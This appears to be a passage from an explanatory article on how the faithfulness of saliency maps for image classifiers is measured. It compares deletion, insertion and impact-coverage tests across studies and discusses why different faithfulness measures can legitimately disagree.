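Results also differed between datasets. On MNIST digits, most attribution methods did significantly better than a random map on nearly every measure. On FashionMNIST, which has clothing images of the same size, Grad-CAM and its variants, guided backpropagation, DeConvNet and SmoothGrad did markedly worse than the other methods. Gevaert and colleagues also compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, a slower method based on it. By most measures, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images, but DeepLIFT did better on the majority of MNIST images. The researchers recommend testing methods separately for each use.

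The two larger studies seem to contradict each other on replacement values. Gevaert and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 on ImageNet between deletion scores computed with different replacement values, and concluded that testing several adds little. Stassin and colleagues found that changing the replacement value could change the ranking of methods almost completely, and recommended testing several.

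The difference lies in what each study correlated. Gevaert and colleagues took one attribution method at a time and compared its scores across images, whereas Stassin and colleagues averaged over images and compared the methods. If the model's score drops easily on some images whatever replaces the pixels, the correlation across images will be high even when the ranking of methods changes. A researcher who wants to rank methods should therefore follow Stassin and colleagues' advice.

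In Poolpol and colleagues' study of breast scans, the leading method also depended on which curve they used and how much of it, even with attention masking throughout. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tied on the full deletion curve, but rollout led over the first 30% of patches (0.110 against 0.117) and Grad-CAM led on insertion (0.637 against 0.621). Both differences are small, and the confidence intervals overlap.

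A larger difference came from whether the maps were class-specific. Some methods explain the score of one class, while raw attention maps show where the network attends regardless of class. To make the two kinds comparable, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific map over the three possible diagnoses. Much of Grad-CAM's lead had come from explaining a single class, since averaging raised its deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 for attention in the last layer.

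### Tests with a known answer

If researchers knew which pixels a network used, they could check pixel flipping directly. Tomsett and colleagues tried to use simple visual puzzles to create cases where those pixels were known. They succeeded only for very simple models, and the results for those models did not resemble those for larger networks.

Adversarial patches provide partial ground truth for testing saliency maps on a real network. An adversarial patch is a small pattern that changes the predicted class when pasted into a photograph. Since the rest of the photograph is unchanged, the patch must have caused the change, and a map for the new class should mark it. The impact coverage test selects as many of the map's top pixels as the patch contains, then divides the area they share with the patch by the total area covered by both.

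Gevaert and colleagues applied impact coverage to ImageNet and two other collections of photographs. Methods with coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM, tended to do best, while deletion favoured a different group, including methods with fine-grained maps. The two tests therefore disagreed systematically. Impact coverage also ranked the methods more consistently from image to image than deletion or insertion did.

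This doesn't prove that deletion was wrong. The patch as a whole changed the prediction, but a few of its pixels may have caused most of the change. A fine-grained map that marked only those pixels would get a low coverage score and a good deletion score. A method that highlights areas of strong contrast could also find the patch without explaining the network.

In 2023, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds that gets closer to a ground truth for saliency maps. They can render the same bird without its beak or wings, so removing a part doesn't leave a black patch in the image. They use the change in the network's output to estimate the part's true importance, then compare that estimate with the importance a map assigns to the part.

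Even this clean removal would not always agree with pixel flipping. In the earlier example, $\min(x_1,x_2)+0.4\,x_3$, removing one input at a time gives importances of 1, 1 and 0.4. A map with these values ranks $x_3$ last, but the map with the best AOPC ranks it second. The tests disagree because clean removal takes each part from an intact image, while pixel flipping removes parts cumulatively. When parts interact, neither test fully describes what the network does.

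### Unreliable scores or several kinds of faithfulness

This disagreement may mean that the scores are unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues warn that rankings based on them can be untrustworthy, and results from Stassin and colleagues support the warning. In the Stassin study, no two measures of faithfulness agreed significantly across all networks and datasets. Other kinds of measure agreed much more closely. For example, two measures of how concise a map is gave nearly identical rankings, with a tau of 0.94 to 1.

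The other reading is that faithfulness has several distinct parts, so sound measures of it can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) develop this position in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They describe a measure of faithfulness by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They express eight existing measures, including AOPC and the insertion score, in this form.

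The eight measures test different claims. AOPC tests whether the prediction depends on the highest-ranked features, in which case removing them should lower the model's score. Insertion tests whether those features are enough to support the prediction. Other measures test whether the map's values match the sizes of the changes in the output. A saliency map doesn't show which of these claims it is meant to support, so Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general demand for faithfulness is incomplete until someone specifies the claim.

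Two of these claims can conflict without any measurement error, as in the earlier example with redundant inputs, $\max(x_1,x_2)+0.4\,x_3$, where all inputs equal 1. One explanation names $x_1$ as the most important input, and another names $x_3$.

| Named input | Fall in score when it is removed | Score when only it remains |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1.0 |
| $x_3$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The prediction depends more on $x_3$, but $x_1$ alone gives a higher score than $x_3$ alone. Each explanation is better by one measure, and improving the measurements would not make the two measures agree.

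Shanklin and colleagues propose choosing a measure to suit the explanation's use. Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. It must give the principal reasons for the refusal, and those reasons must be factors that the lender's model scored. These rules settle some of the choices but leave others open, such as how to divide attribution among interacting factors. The argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how much of the disagreement in image experiments comes from differences in the claims.

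The experiments suggest that both explanations apply, to different parts of the disagreement. Deletion and insertion measure different things, so a method can legitimately score well on one and poorly on the other. But if a deletion ranking changes when grey squares replace black ones, the claim being tested about the photograph is usually still the same. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of replacement may be part of the claim in some settings and a source of measurement error in others. When a test is meant to show which pixels the network used in an ordinary photograph, it is hard to see why the answer should depend on the colour of the mask.

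Their scheme also helps explain why random orderings succeed. If the claim is only that blacking out pixels in a given order quickly lowers the output, it can be true of a random ordering, and the test measures this correctly. But people mean something else when they call a saliency map faithful.
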